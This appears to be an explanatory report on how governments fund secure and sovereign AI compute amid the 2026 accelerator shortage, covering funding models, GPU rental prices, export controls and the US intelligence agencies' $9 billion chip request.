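# Government funding for secure AI compute in a market short of accelerators

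## What is secure compute, and how do governments pay for it?

Governments pay for the computing capacity behind artificial intelligence (AI), meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. They want this capacity for spy agencies and armed forces, for university researchers and young companies, and in case foreign suppliers refuse to serve them. They are buying in a crowded market. AI companies want to add capacity faster than their suppliers can deliver it, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), and five large American technology firms planned almost $700 billion of capital investment in 2026, most of it for AI. Politicians and salespeople call the capacity governments buy "secure" or "sovereign" compute, and each word has several meanings.

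In the spring of 2026, American spy agencies and the AI company Anthropic were both short of advanced chips. The Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency struggled to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their secret networks, which did not have enough of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions need. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for such chips and the facilities to run them, subject to a vote in Congress, and had moved $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner. Anthropic, meanwhile, had outages and at times had to ration its chatbot Claude at peak hours. Its new model, Mythos, could run on older chips but ran more efficiently on the chips the agencies wanted. Until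 factories make more Grace Blackwells, buying them for the agencies leaves fewer for AI companies.

### Chips, hours and the firms that sell them

Accelerators are chips that do very many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because the design began in video games, and Google's are called TPUs. An accelerator is no use by itself. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Davies and Vipra (2025) include in "compute" the software that lets programmers use the chips (CUDA, for Nvidia's) and the servers, cabling and cooling around them.

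Firms rent out this capacity in GPU-hours, and governments often grant it in the same unit. One GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour, so a server with eight accelerators provides 192 GPU-hours a day. The unit doesn't measure chip performance. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, so a promise of a million GPU-hours can mean very different amounts of computing depending on the generation used.

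Models need compute at two stages, training and inference. Training produces the model. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, likens it to designing and prototyping an aircraft: a long, intensive job with a fairly predictable draw of electricity, usually in a dedicated facility. Inference, which means running the model, continues for as long as anyone uses it, and the compute it needs rises and falls with demand. Anthropic rationed use at peak hours because it was short of compute for inference. The spy agencies also lacked inference capacity, because they had nowhere suitable to run ChatGPT even though it was a finished product. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats a classification of countries from earlier research into a "Compute North", with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South",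 which can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert", with no meaningful capacity.

Most users rent time on accelerators rather than owning them. They rent from the large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle are the main American ones) or from smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out GPUs. In the three months to late October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres, of which $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud operators and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The five customers it lists as already receiving Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, are CoreWeave, Nebius and three of the large clouds. A ministry that needs current chips quickly will probably have to approach one of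 these companies.

### Four meanings of "secure" and "sovereign"

A government that asks for secure or sovereign compute may want any of four things, and a data centre can have one without the rest.

A government may want an assured supply of compute, meaning hours that are available whenever it needs them. An ordinary commercial data centre can provide this under a long enough contract. The American agencies could get around their shortage of assured supply by doing some of the work on their unclassified networks, using the same commercial data centres as the general public. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

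A facility's protection against theft, spying and sabotage is separate from a government's right to use its computers. Protection depends on measures such as guards, vetted staff and isolated networks, and the research organisation RAND grades it on a five-step scale by how capable an attacker the facility could withstand. An AI company might guard its own training site to a high grade on that scale without the host country's government having any right to use the machines.

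The data centres that Amazon runs for the spy agencies have official permission to handle classified work. They are physically separate from the public internet and follow stricter security rules than commercial sites. In May 2026 they lacked the current chips. More money could not fix that quickly, because Grace Blackwells need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, and a company cannot readily convert a commercial data centre to secret work.

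Finally, there is control under domestic law. Governments often pursue it by asking for data centres inside their borders, but location is a weak test of control. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used public information to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value was 56%. The figures are rough because they rely on news reports and announcements up to the third quarter of 2024 and use money invested as a stand-in for computing capacity. Projects worth 36% of the total also had no identifiable operator, so the American share could be a good deal higher.

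The operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, as well as over whatever happens on its soil. The usual example is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can compel a US-based company to hand over data that it stores abroad. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, reports growing worry about the act even among American allies. (Power to demand data is not the same as power to switch a data centre off, though a government nervous about one will usually be nervous about the other.)

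Compute sovereignty also depends on the chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three levels of sovereignty: where the data centre is, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the chip vendor. A country can have sovereignty at one level and lack it at another. According to Nvidia, Sarvam built its Indian AI platform entirely on domestic infrastructure, with data and computing resources under national control, but the platform runs on Nvidia GPUs. India therefore has a strong claim to legal control over the machines it has, but no assured supply of new ones.

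Very few countries could pass at all three levels, and some are not trying to. The British government's AI plan, as Chatham House describes it, includes compute that the state owns or allocates, compute that private firms own in Britain, and compute abroad through foreign partners. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

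Sellers can benefit from the loose meaning of "sovereign". In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments, and warn that the sellers may end up deciding what sovereignty means. Governments can address this by asking for something definite enough to check. Sovereign compute can be defined as capacity that a state can keep using under its own law if a foreign company or government objects. Secure compute is capacity protected against theft, spying and sabotage to a stated standard. A ministry may need both, and has to pay for them separately.

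### Ways of paying

Davies and Vipra use "public compute" for any scheme in which government funds give particular groups access to computing resources. That covers most of what governments do for researchers and start-ups. Including arrangements for secret work and state help for private builders, governments have seven main ways to pay for compute. These differ in who owns the machines and who bears the losses if a project goes badly.

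| Way of paying | Who owns the machines | Who bears the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a public cluster | The state or a public body | The state, if costs overrun, the chips age or too few users come |
| Renting capacity | The cloud company | The state, for hours it reserves and does not use; the company, for ageing chips |
| Vouchers or discounted hours | The cloud company | The state, up to the value of the vouchers; users, if prices rise |
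| Loans and guarantees | The borrower | The state, if the borrower cannot repay |
| Land and permits | The company that builds | The company, for the machines; the public, for strain on land, power and water |
| Equity | A company that the state owns in whole or part | The state and any other shareholders, who also share the profits |
| Advance purchase commitment | The supplier, until delivery | The supplier, until the product meets the standard; then the state, which must buy |

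Building its own machines gives a government the most control over who uses them, but also the most ways to lose money. Large public supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2024 Britain shelved a planned supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million over five to six years, so the risks are political as well as technical. Procurement of older scientific machines often took more than five years, which spans several generations of accelerators. The European Union splits the cost of its joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, equally with member states.

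American spy agencies rent most of their computing capacity for classified AI. Amazon has announced a $50 billion effort to upgrade its cloud services for government. When agencies rent, the cloud provider pays to replace old chips, but the agencies can use only the chips it has chosen to install. This limit caused them difficulty in 2026.

Vouchers let users choose their compute provider. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reports that some Chinese cities give AI start-ups and researchers vouchers covering 40–50% of the price of computing time. Vouchers are quick to set up and easy to stop, but the report identifies two drawbacks. They may subsidise the companies that already dominate the market, and they don't reduce dependence on those companies. Many schemes use more than one funding method. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource,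 which gives American researchers access to compute, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from private companies.

The remaining four use public resources to support someone else's data centre. A loan guarantee costs the treasury nothing when a minister signs it, which makes it attractive but easy to underprice. Where suitable sites are hard to find, help with land and power can be worth more to a builder than cash. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan steers new data centres to western provinces, where energy is cheaper. Saudi Arabia has gone furthest in taking equity, through HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the state's Public Investment Fund. Davies and Vipra found that public compute schemes elsewhere rarely require shares or a cut of the profits.

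An advance purchase commitment suits a product that nobody sells yet. The government promises to buy, on agreed terms, the first product that meets its standard, and pays nothing if no supplier succeeds. A data centre that could withstand the most capable foreign spy services might be such a product. The weakness of this approach is that the government has to write the standard before anyone has built the product.

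### What governments say they want, and how they came to want it

Governments give five main reasons for this spending. The first is security. They argue that armed forces and spy agencies need the best AI systems, and Britain's 2025 defence review calls advanced AI essential to the next generation of defence. The second is science. Governments say that researchers cannot pay market prices, and that subjects with little commercial appeal, including some work on AI safety, will be neglected without public machines. The third is industrial policy. Canada presents its public supercomputers and its fund to help companies buy compute as drivers of economic growth. The fourth is independence. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants a system in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. The fifth is influence over the companies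 that develop AI, which a government can seek by attaching conditions to its help, such as safety requirements or a duty to publish results.

Davies and Vipra note the tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of uses in the public interest. When the stock of accelerators is fixed, giving hours to a promising company so it could catch up with foreign rivals leaves fewer for hospitals and universities.

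Governments first funded powerful computers for security and science. American defence money paid for much of the early development of supercomputers, including the CDC 6600 and ILLIAC IV, and the national laboratories used them heavily. The Department of Energy's laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Argonne, went on to run some of the world's most powerful computers for work ranging from climate modelling to nuclear weapons simulation. European countries put more emphasis on sharing computers, first through a partnership they set up in 2010 and then through EuroHPC from 2018. All these computers served a fairly small group of academics and government scientists, and most used general-purpose processors that are poorly suited to AI.

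Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Developers then found that using much more compute gave much better results. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a rush for GPUs, and universities and small companies struggled to get them. Governments responded with programmes specifically for AI. The United States and Britain each started a national research resource, and India set aside about $600 million to subsidise GPUs.

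Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, has encouraged governments to build their own AI infrastructure. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that every country needs such infrastructure, both for the economic gain and to protect its culture. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). He added that building it was neither very costly nor very hard. Nvidia published its account of the speech under the title "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI", but a later Nvidia version of the post drops the word "sovereign". *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) describes five elements of a national AI strategy that the company set out in July 2026, including locally owned "AI factories", its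 name for data centres that train and run AI.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put the company's "sovereign AI" business at over $30 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, more than three times the year before, with Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as leading markets, according to the Indian news site New Kerala in *NVIDIA CEO*. That is about 14% of the $215.9 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the same year. Nvidia decides which sales count as sovereign, so the figure is a poor guide to how much governments themselves spent.

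Nvidia's interest in the sale does not make its advice wrong, but one of its claims needs care. Nvidia says that a country which hosts and operates its AI locally can keep it subject only to local laws and policies. Close to half of the investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded had an American operator, and a local operator would still have to get its next chips from a company under American law.

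## How scarce are AI accelerators, and who gets them first?

In early 2026 a company or ministry could have the money to rent accelerators and still find none. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry and also arranges rentals, looked for 64 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a small order by the standards of AI companies. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, half the suppliers the firm asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. By the end of November some sellers had servers they could not find customers for, though the rent on Nvidia's widely used B200 chip was still far above its late-summer level.

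### From wafer to working machine

Nvidia designs its accelerators but doesn't manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit, a server maker builds the units into cabinets, and a data centre supplies power and cooling. The stage with the least capacity limits the number of working machines.

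SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that N3, one of TSMC's advanced wafer processes, and several kinds of memory were in tight supply. The shortage of ordinary memory was pushing contract prices for two common types towards four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centre equipment, so fewer accelerators became available to rent.

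These stages expand at very different speeds. Wafer factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there only in late 2024. SK Hynix planned about a year and a half for construction alone at its M15X memory plant in South Korea, with full output to come later. Packaging has grown faster, and in 2024 TSMC roughly doubled its capacity for the kind Nvidia uses. A data centre can be ready even sooner if the building already exists. Elon Musk's xAI fitted out its first cluster in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days. Grid connections can take much longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the data centres of northern Virginia, warned that large new sites could wait up to seven years for one.

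Nvidia secures its place in the supply chain by promising to buy years of output. Its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A government sponsoring a domestic accelerator would need wafers and memory that Nvidia and its largest rivals had not already reserved.

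### How fast capacity grows, and who holds it

Supply is growing quickly, but demand has grown faster. The research institute Epoch AI counts AI chips in "H100-equivalents", based on the maximum number of simple 8-bit calculations each can do per second. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2026, and those chips alone could draw over 10 gigawatts of power.

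The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they could reflect chance or a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Google's TPUs are also adding to the growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of TPUs shipped through Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

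Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes three quarters of Google's share to its own TPUs. Google can therefore expand without waiting for Nvidia, though it still needs wafers and memory.

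Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

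That leaves a lot of compute with others, but the frontier developers' share is likely to rise. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the supply of new chips. It also estimates that Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, more than the whole secret request for the American spy agencies.

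### What an hour costs

Most renting happens under private contracts with unpublished prices, so each price index covers only part of the market. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about one-year contracts for the H100, a chip from 2022. The surveyed price rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected the H100 to become much cheaper once the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) arrived.

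The same firm's other H100 index barely moved, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes this index as a blend of survey results and prices collected hourly from cloud companies and marketplaces, with the largest clouds weighted most heavily. Clouds tend to leave the price of on-demand computing (hours sold without a contract) unchanged for long periods, even as their machines fill up. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so an official who looked only at posted prices that spring would have missed the shortage.

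Advertised prices can also exceed what customers pay. In mid-October the middle advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions with smaller clouds was $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The trading platform Ornn bases its index on completed deals, and the index responds quickly to short-term market changes. Ornn's figures for the B200 show the steepest climb of the year. Tunguz (2026) used them to trace the spring jump in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, and the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported on them in September in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The Chinese financial site 中财网 extended the series to early December in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

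| Date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | What the price measures | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Short-term deals (Ornn) | Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Short-term deals (Ornn) | Tunguz |
| Early September 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn index | 정 |
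| Early September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn index | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Transactions with smaller clouds | EconoTimes |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $8.92 | Ornn index | 中财网 |

The H100 rows come from more than one index, so the drop from $3.28 to $2.74 may reflect the change of index as much as a change in the market. The H100's rent had also moved between the mid-$2 range and the $3 range in the 30 days to early September. The B200 rows are easier to compare because they all come from Ornn, and they show the rent nearly quadrupling in nine months. 中财网 reports that a cloud company could recover the chip's price in about nine months at December's rate.

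### Shortage or glut?

The evidence began to conflict in November 2026. On its earnings call that month, Nvidia said it expected demand for compute to stay strong and raised its growth forecast for the following year, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale.

Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. On 3 December, the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were looking for others to take them.

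SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, provided the clearest case of falling rents. Parekh (2026), in the technology business newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers already paid. After Anthropic declined to renew a lease on some 50,000 H200s, SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 per GPU-hour, some 23% below the market rate. On Ornn's index, the price of the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and that of the B200 about 9% since early November.

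The market has not collapsed. The B200 still cost about 40% more to rent in early December than three months before. In the week to 28 November, its rent rose again while the B300's fell, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut early, since most of its leases are short and many newer chips are due in 2027. Most likely, the premium paid by small and hurried renters shrank first, while demand for well-run clusters of recent chips held up.

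Servers can go unsold while rents stay high, because a server can't be rented out until it is installed somewhere with power. 中财网 reports concern that more chips may be delivered than data centres can house. If that happens, accelerators will become cheaper to buy while computing time stays expensive, and a government with a site and a power connection will be better placed than one with only a budget for chips.

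Demand could weaken as well. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for, fell sharply. People used more AI, but growth in spending on it slowed. AI companies can't keep paying more for computing time and charging less for its output indefinitely, unless each hour of computing produces far more than before. On the supply side, JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

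### Who the sellers serve first

Accelerator rents rose in 2026, but not enough to balance supply and demand, so sellers also chose their customers. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies competed to fill their machines until late 2025, but by March 2026 they could ask for larger upfront payments and longer contracts, pick start and end dates that suited their own schedules, and wait for the customers they preferred.

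Cloud companies mostly prefer AI companies that sign for four or five years. These deals often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. One sale of that size replaces dozens of small ones. It also helps the cloud company borrow, because a lender can match the loan to the length of the contract and needn't worry about the price of a GPU-hour in year four. Sometimes a giant cloud company with an excellent credit rating signs instead and resells the capacity to the AI company, which reassures the lender.

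Customers usually pay about a quarter of a contract's value in advance. Prepayments of more than 20% used to be unusual on the longest contracts, but AI companies began to accept them to secure supply. They also kept renewing leases on older H100s, in some cases at the price they agreed two or three years earlier, which kept those machines off the open market.

Customers pay much less for computing power under longer contracts. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared cloud companies' annual revenue per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave earned about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. IREN earned over $20 million on recent three-year contracts, and several companies earned between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At about 480 Grace Blackwell chips per megawatt, that is around $9.50 per GPU-hour for the short contracts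 and $2.30 to $4.45 for the five-year ones.

Part of that gap is due to timing, because Microsoft signed the cheapest of the five-year deals in November 2025, before rents rose sharply. Companies also count megawatts differently. Even so, a customer who can commit for only a few months probably pays at least twice as much for the same machine as one who commits for five years.

### Why a public buyer waits

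A typical public body is creditworthy but does badly on almost everything else that sellers want. Its parliament approves money one year at a time, while the best prices go to buyers who sign for five years. US federal agencies generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, and procurement law caps what they may pay before work begins on a commercial contract at 15% of the price, well below the customary 25%. A public tender also has to allow time for rivals to bid and losers to complain, and a cloud company with a free cluster has little reason to wait when an AI company is ready to sign this week.

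Rising rents made delay expensive. A ministry that budgeted $1.7 million in October 2025 for a million H100 hours at the one-year contract price would have bought only about 723,000 hours with that money by March 2026, if it could find a seller. Rents rose by 15% to 20% in one month that winter, faster than most public bodies could have revised a budget.

A legislature can get round this by approving several years of spending at once, or a government can rent through a large cloud company that already has chips on order. The White House used a third option when it shifted money between budgets for the spy agencies. Governments also have the advantage of rarely defaulting, so a multi-year contract with a ministry ought to be nearly as good a basis for a loan as one with Microsoft.

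Slow buyers can also gain if prices fall. A ministry that did not buy in spring 2026 might rent H200s from SpaceX in early 2027 for less than the autumn rate, while one that rushed into a five-year contract in October could be paying peak prices for ageing chips. The case for reforming public procurement is strong if the shortage lasts, but weaker if November's price cuts were the start of a long decline.

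### Export licences and American buyers

Some foreign governments must also wait for American approval, because the United States requires licences to export advanced accelerators to China and some other countries. It therefore partly decides where scarce chips go. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a much wider system that would have capped the computing power most countries could import, including friendly ones such as Poland, Switzerland and India. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

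Controls on China have had a visible effect. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Such a rule can take effect before the department has considered public comments. SemiAnalysis expects suppliers to redirect some of those chips to the United States, which may have contributed to the softer rents there. Data centres already running in Malaysia or Indonesia can't move so easily and may need new tenants,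 which could include a government in the region with money available.

Some members of Congress want to go beyond licences and give American customers priority in buying chips. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have made sellers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". Supporters argued that American start-ups and universities were waiting for chips that Nvidia was ready to sell to a rival country. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others. If so, the act would have required little of the company beyond paperwork, though a right of first refusal also lets domestic buyers delay an export while they decide whether to buy.

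The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The Commerce Department applied a similar idea to export licences in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case, provided that the seller certified that the sales would not adversely affect American orders and that sales to China stayed below half the volume sold in the United States. Any buyer-priority bill that this Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

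## Why do defence and intelligence agencies need computers of their own?

Intelligence agencies hold material that they are not allowed to put on a computer connected to the public internet. An analyst who wants a language model to search intercepted messages for one that colleagues missed must send those messages to the machine running the model. On a commercial service, that machine belongs to someone else and sits on a shared network. A foreign intelligence service could learn whom the agency is watching from the analyst's questions alone.

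Agencies also worry about losing access. In June 2026, President Trump told them to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Copying a model onto an isolated government network meets much of that demand because the developer cannot connect to it remotely, but the agency still needs the developer for the next version.

Neither reason proves that agencies need the newest chips. A New York Times story, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer in May, offers some evidence that they can manage without them. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep using Mythos, a leading model from Anthropic, partly because it also runs on the previous generation of chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT were not available on those chips, so an agency with older hardware had a more limited choice of models.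 New chips alone would not have given the NSA access to those versions, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency and the two sides still had to negotiate a separate deal.

### Why money alone did not fix the shortage

American intelligence agencies have rented classified computing for more than a decade. In 2013, the CIA signed a contract with Amazon worth about $600 million, and other agencies and cloud companies followed. A classified cloud works much like a commercial one for its users, but the provider has to build and run it differently.

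Because the network is cut off from the internet, staff bring in each software update and new model through a controlled transfer and check it on the way. Federal standards for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence cover walls, doors, alarms and stray electronic signals from equipment. An official has to approve the finished site before anyone can use it, and the people who maintain the machines need security clearances. A company converting an ordinary data centre would have to meet these requirements in a building full of other customers' equipment, which is often harder than building a new one.

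The new chips also need more power and cooling than many older data halls can supply. Nvidia's standard Grace Blackwell cabinet holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 120 kilowatts. Many older halls allow around 10 kilowatts per cabinet and cool the machines with air. A hall with one megawatt for 100 old cabinets could power only eight new ones, and it would need pipes to carry liquid to the chips. Electricians and plumbers can install the extra power and cooling, but on a classified site they need clearances or escorts.

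The agencies were short of suitable data centres as well as chips. The Times reported that they would have faced a significant delay even if Congress had approved the money immediately, because Amazon and the other providers had not yet built the facilities. It also blamed the agencies' earlier budgets, which had set aside too little for such facilities.

Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported that Amazon would give American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. That is more than the $800 million the White House moved from other budgets, but credits only lower the price of computing time and don't add chips to a full data centre. They also give agencies a reason to stay with Amazon.

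Isolation also raises running costs. When one customer of a commercial cloud doesn't need a machine, the company can rent it to another. A classified cloud has few customers, and they are likely to be busy at the same time, such as in the first days of a war. It needs spare machines for those days, and it can't rent them to the public in between.

### What $9 billion buys

In August 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. At that price, $9 billion would pay for 150 to 180 megawatts. The cloud industry's rough figure is 480 Grace Blackwell chips per megawatt, so that is about 72,000 to 86,000 chips. The $800 million would pay for 13 to 16 megawatts, or about 6,400 to 7,700 chips.

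Renting would provide a similar amount of capacity. The five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors compared cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million per megawatt each year, so $9 billion would rent roughly 95 to 185 megawatts for five years.

Both estimates are probably too high, because memory has become much more expensive since Huang spoke and neither calculation includes the cost of secrecy. Still, the request would buy roughly what an AI company gets from one or two ordinary 100-megawatt contracts with a cloud company, and less than the largest single deals provide. That is a lot of compute for agencies that mainly run finished models, but too little to train a model that competes with the frontier developers' best.

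The chip request is also large for the agencies themselves. It equals about 11% of the national intelligence budget request for 2027, which was $81.9 billion according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Experts told the Times that agencies would probably need more later.

The armed forces have a separate, larger plan called "AI Arsenal". Under it, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion in the 2027 budget for AI supercomputers and secure data centres, ExecutiveGov reported. At Huang's prices, that would buy roughly half a gigawatt of capacity.

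### What Congress has done since

Nobody outside the government knows for certain whether Congress has approved the $9 billion. The money would most likely be in the emergency budget request that the White House sent on 24 June 2026, mainly to cover the war with Iran and rebuild stocks of munitions. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $67.1 billion for defence, including $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs" and $5.1 billion for "Cybersecurity and Autonomy". The White House published no further detail on either line.

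Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Senate appropriators a little more detail on 21 July. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026) includes "advanced computing" in an $11.6 billion item with drones, satellites and cyber defence. That item almost exactly equals the sum of three lines in the June request, for drones, space-based tracking, and cybersecurity and autonomy. If the match is right, the advanced computing belongs to the $5.1 billion line, which is too small to include the whole $9 billion.

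The $12.1 billion classified line is big enough to include a large purchase of chips for the spy agencies. In *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), Cancian and Park of the Washington think tank CSIS assumed that only about $1 billion of it was for the war, and that the rest would go to secret procurement and intelligence work. Hegseth also asked Congress to treat any intelligence money in the bill as specifically authorised. Agencies need that because American law requires Congress to authorise intelligence spending as well as appropriate it. All this is consistent with a large chip purchase, but equally consistent with other secret spending, such as on a new satellite.

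In July, the House passed more than $1 trillion for the Pentagon alongside a budget blueprint for war funding (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). Such a blueprint allows the Senate to pass a spending bill by simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation, but releases no money itself. AP's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026) reported that the vote was narrow and the package's future in the Senate was uncertain.

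The Senate Appropriations Committee's 2027 defence bill would give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies nearly $1.1 trillion. It was still a draft when Lawrence (2026) covered it on 19 November in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The bill would also turn nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted as one-time money into regular annual funding, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Progress needs steady increases, the committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone." This reasoning applies well to data centres, because an agency that buys chips with one-time money still has to pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips from later budgets.

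The intelligence committee's bill, which authorises the agencies' spending for 2027, has eleven public sections on AI, covering matters such as labelling AI output and sharing threat information with developers. The spending amounts are in a classified annex that has the force of law, so Congress could approve the whole request without telling the public.

When a fiscal year begins without a full budget, Congress usually passes a stopgap that holds spending near its old level and bars most new projects. The armed forces spent all of fiscal year 2025 under one. If Congress doesn't finish the 2027 defence bill by 3 January, the next Congress will have to start again.

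Agencies need money for software as well as chips. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the June request had no dedicated money for AI software. Commands mostly buy software with money from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained those accounts. Lackey discloses that he works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military. The complaint is still fair, because a secure data centre full of new chips is of little use to a command that can't afford the programs to run on it.

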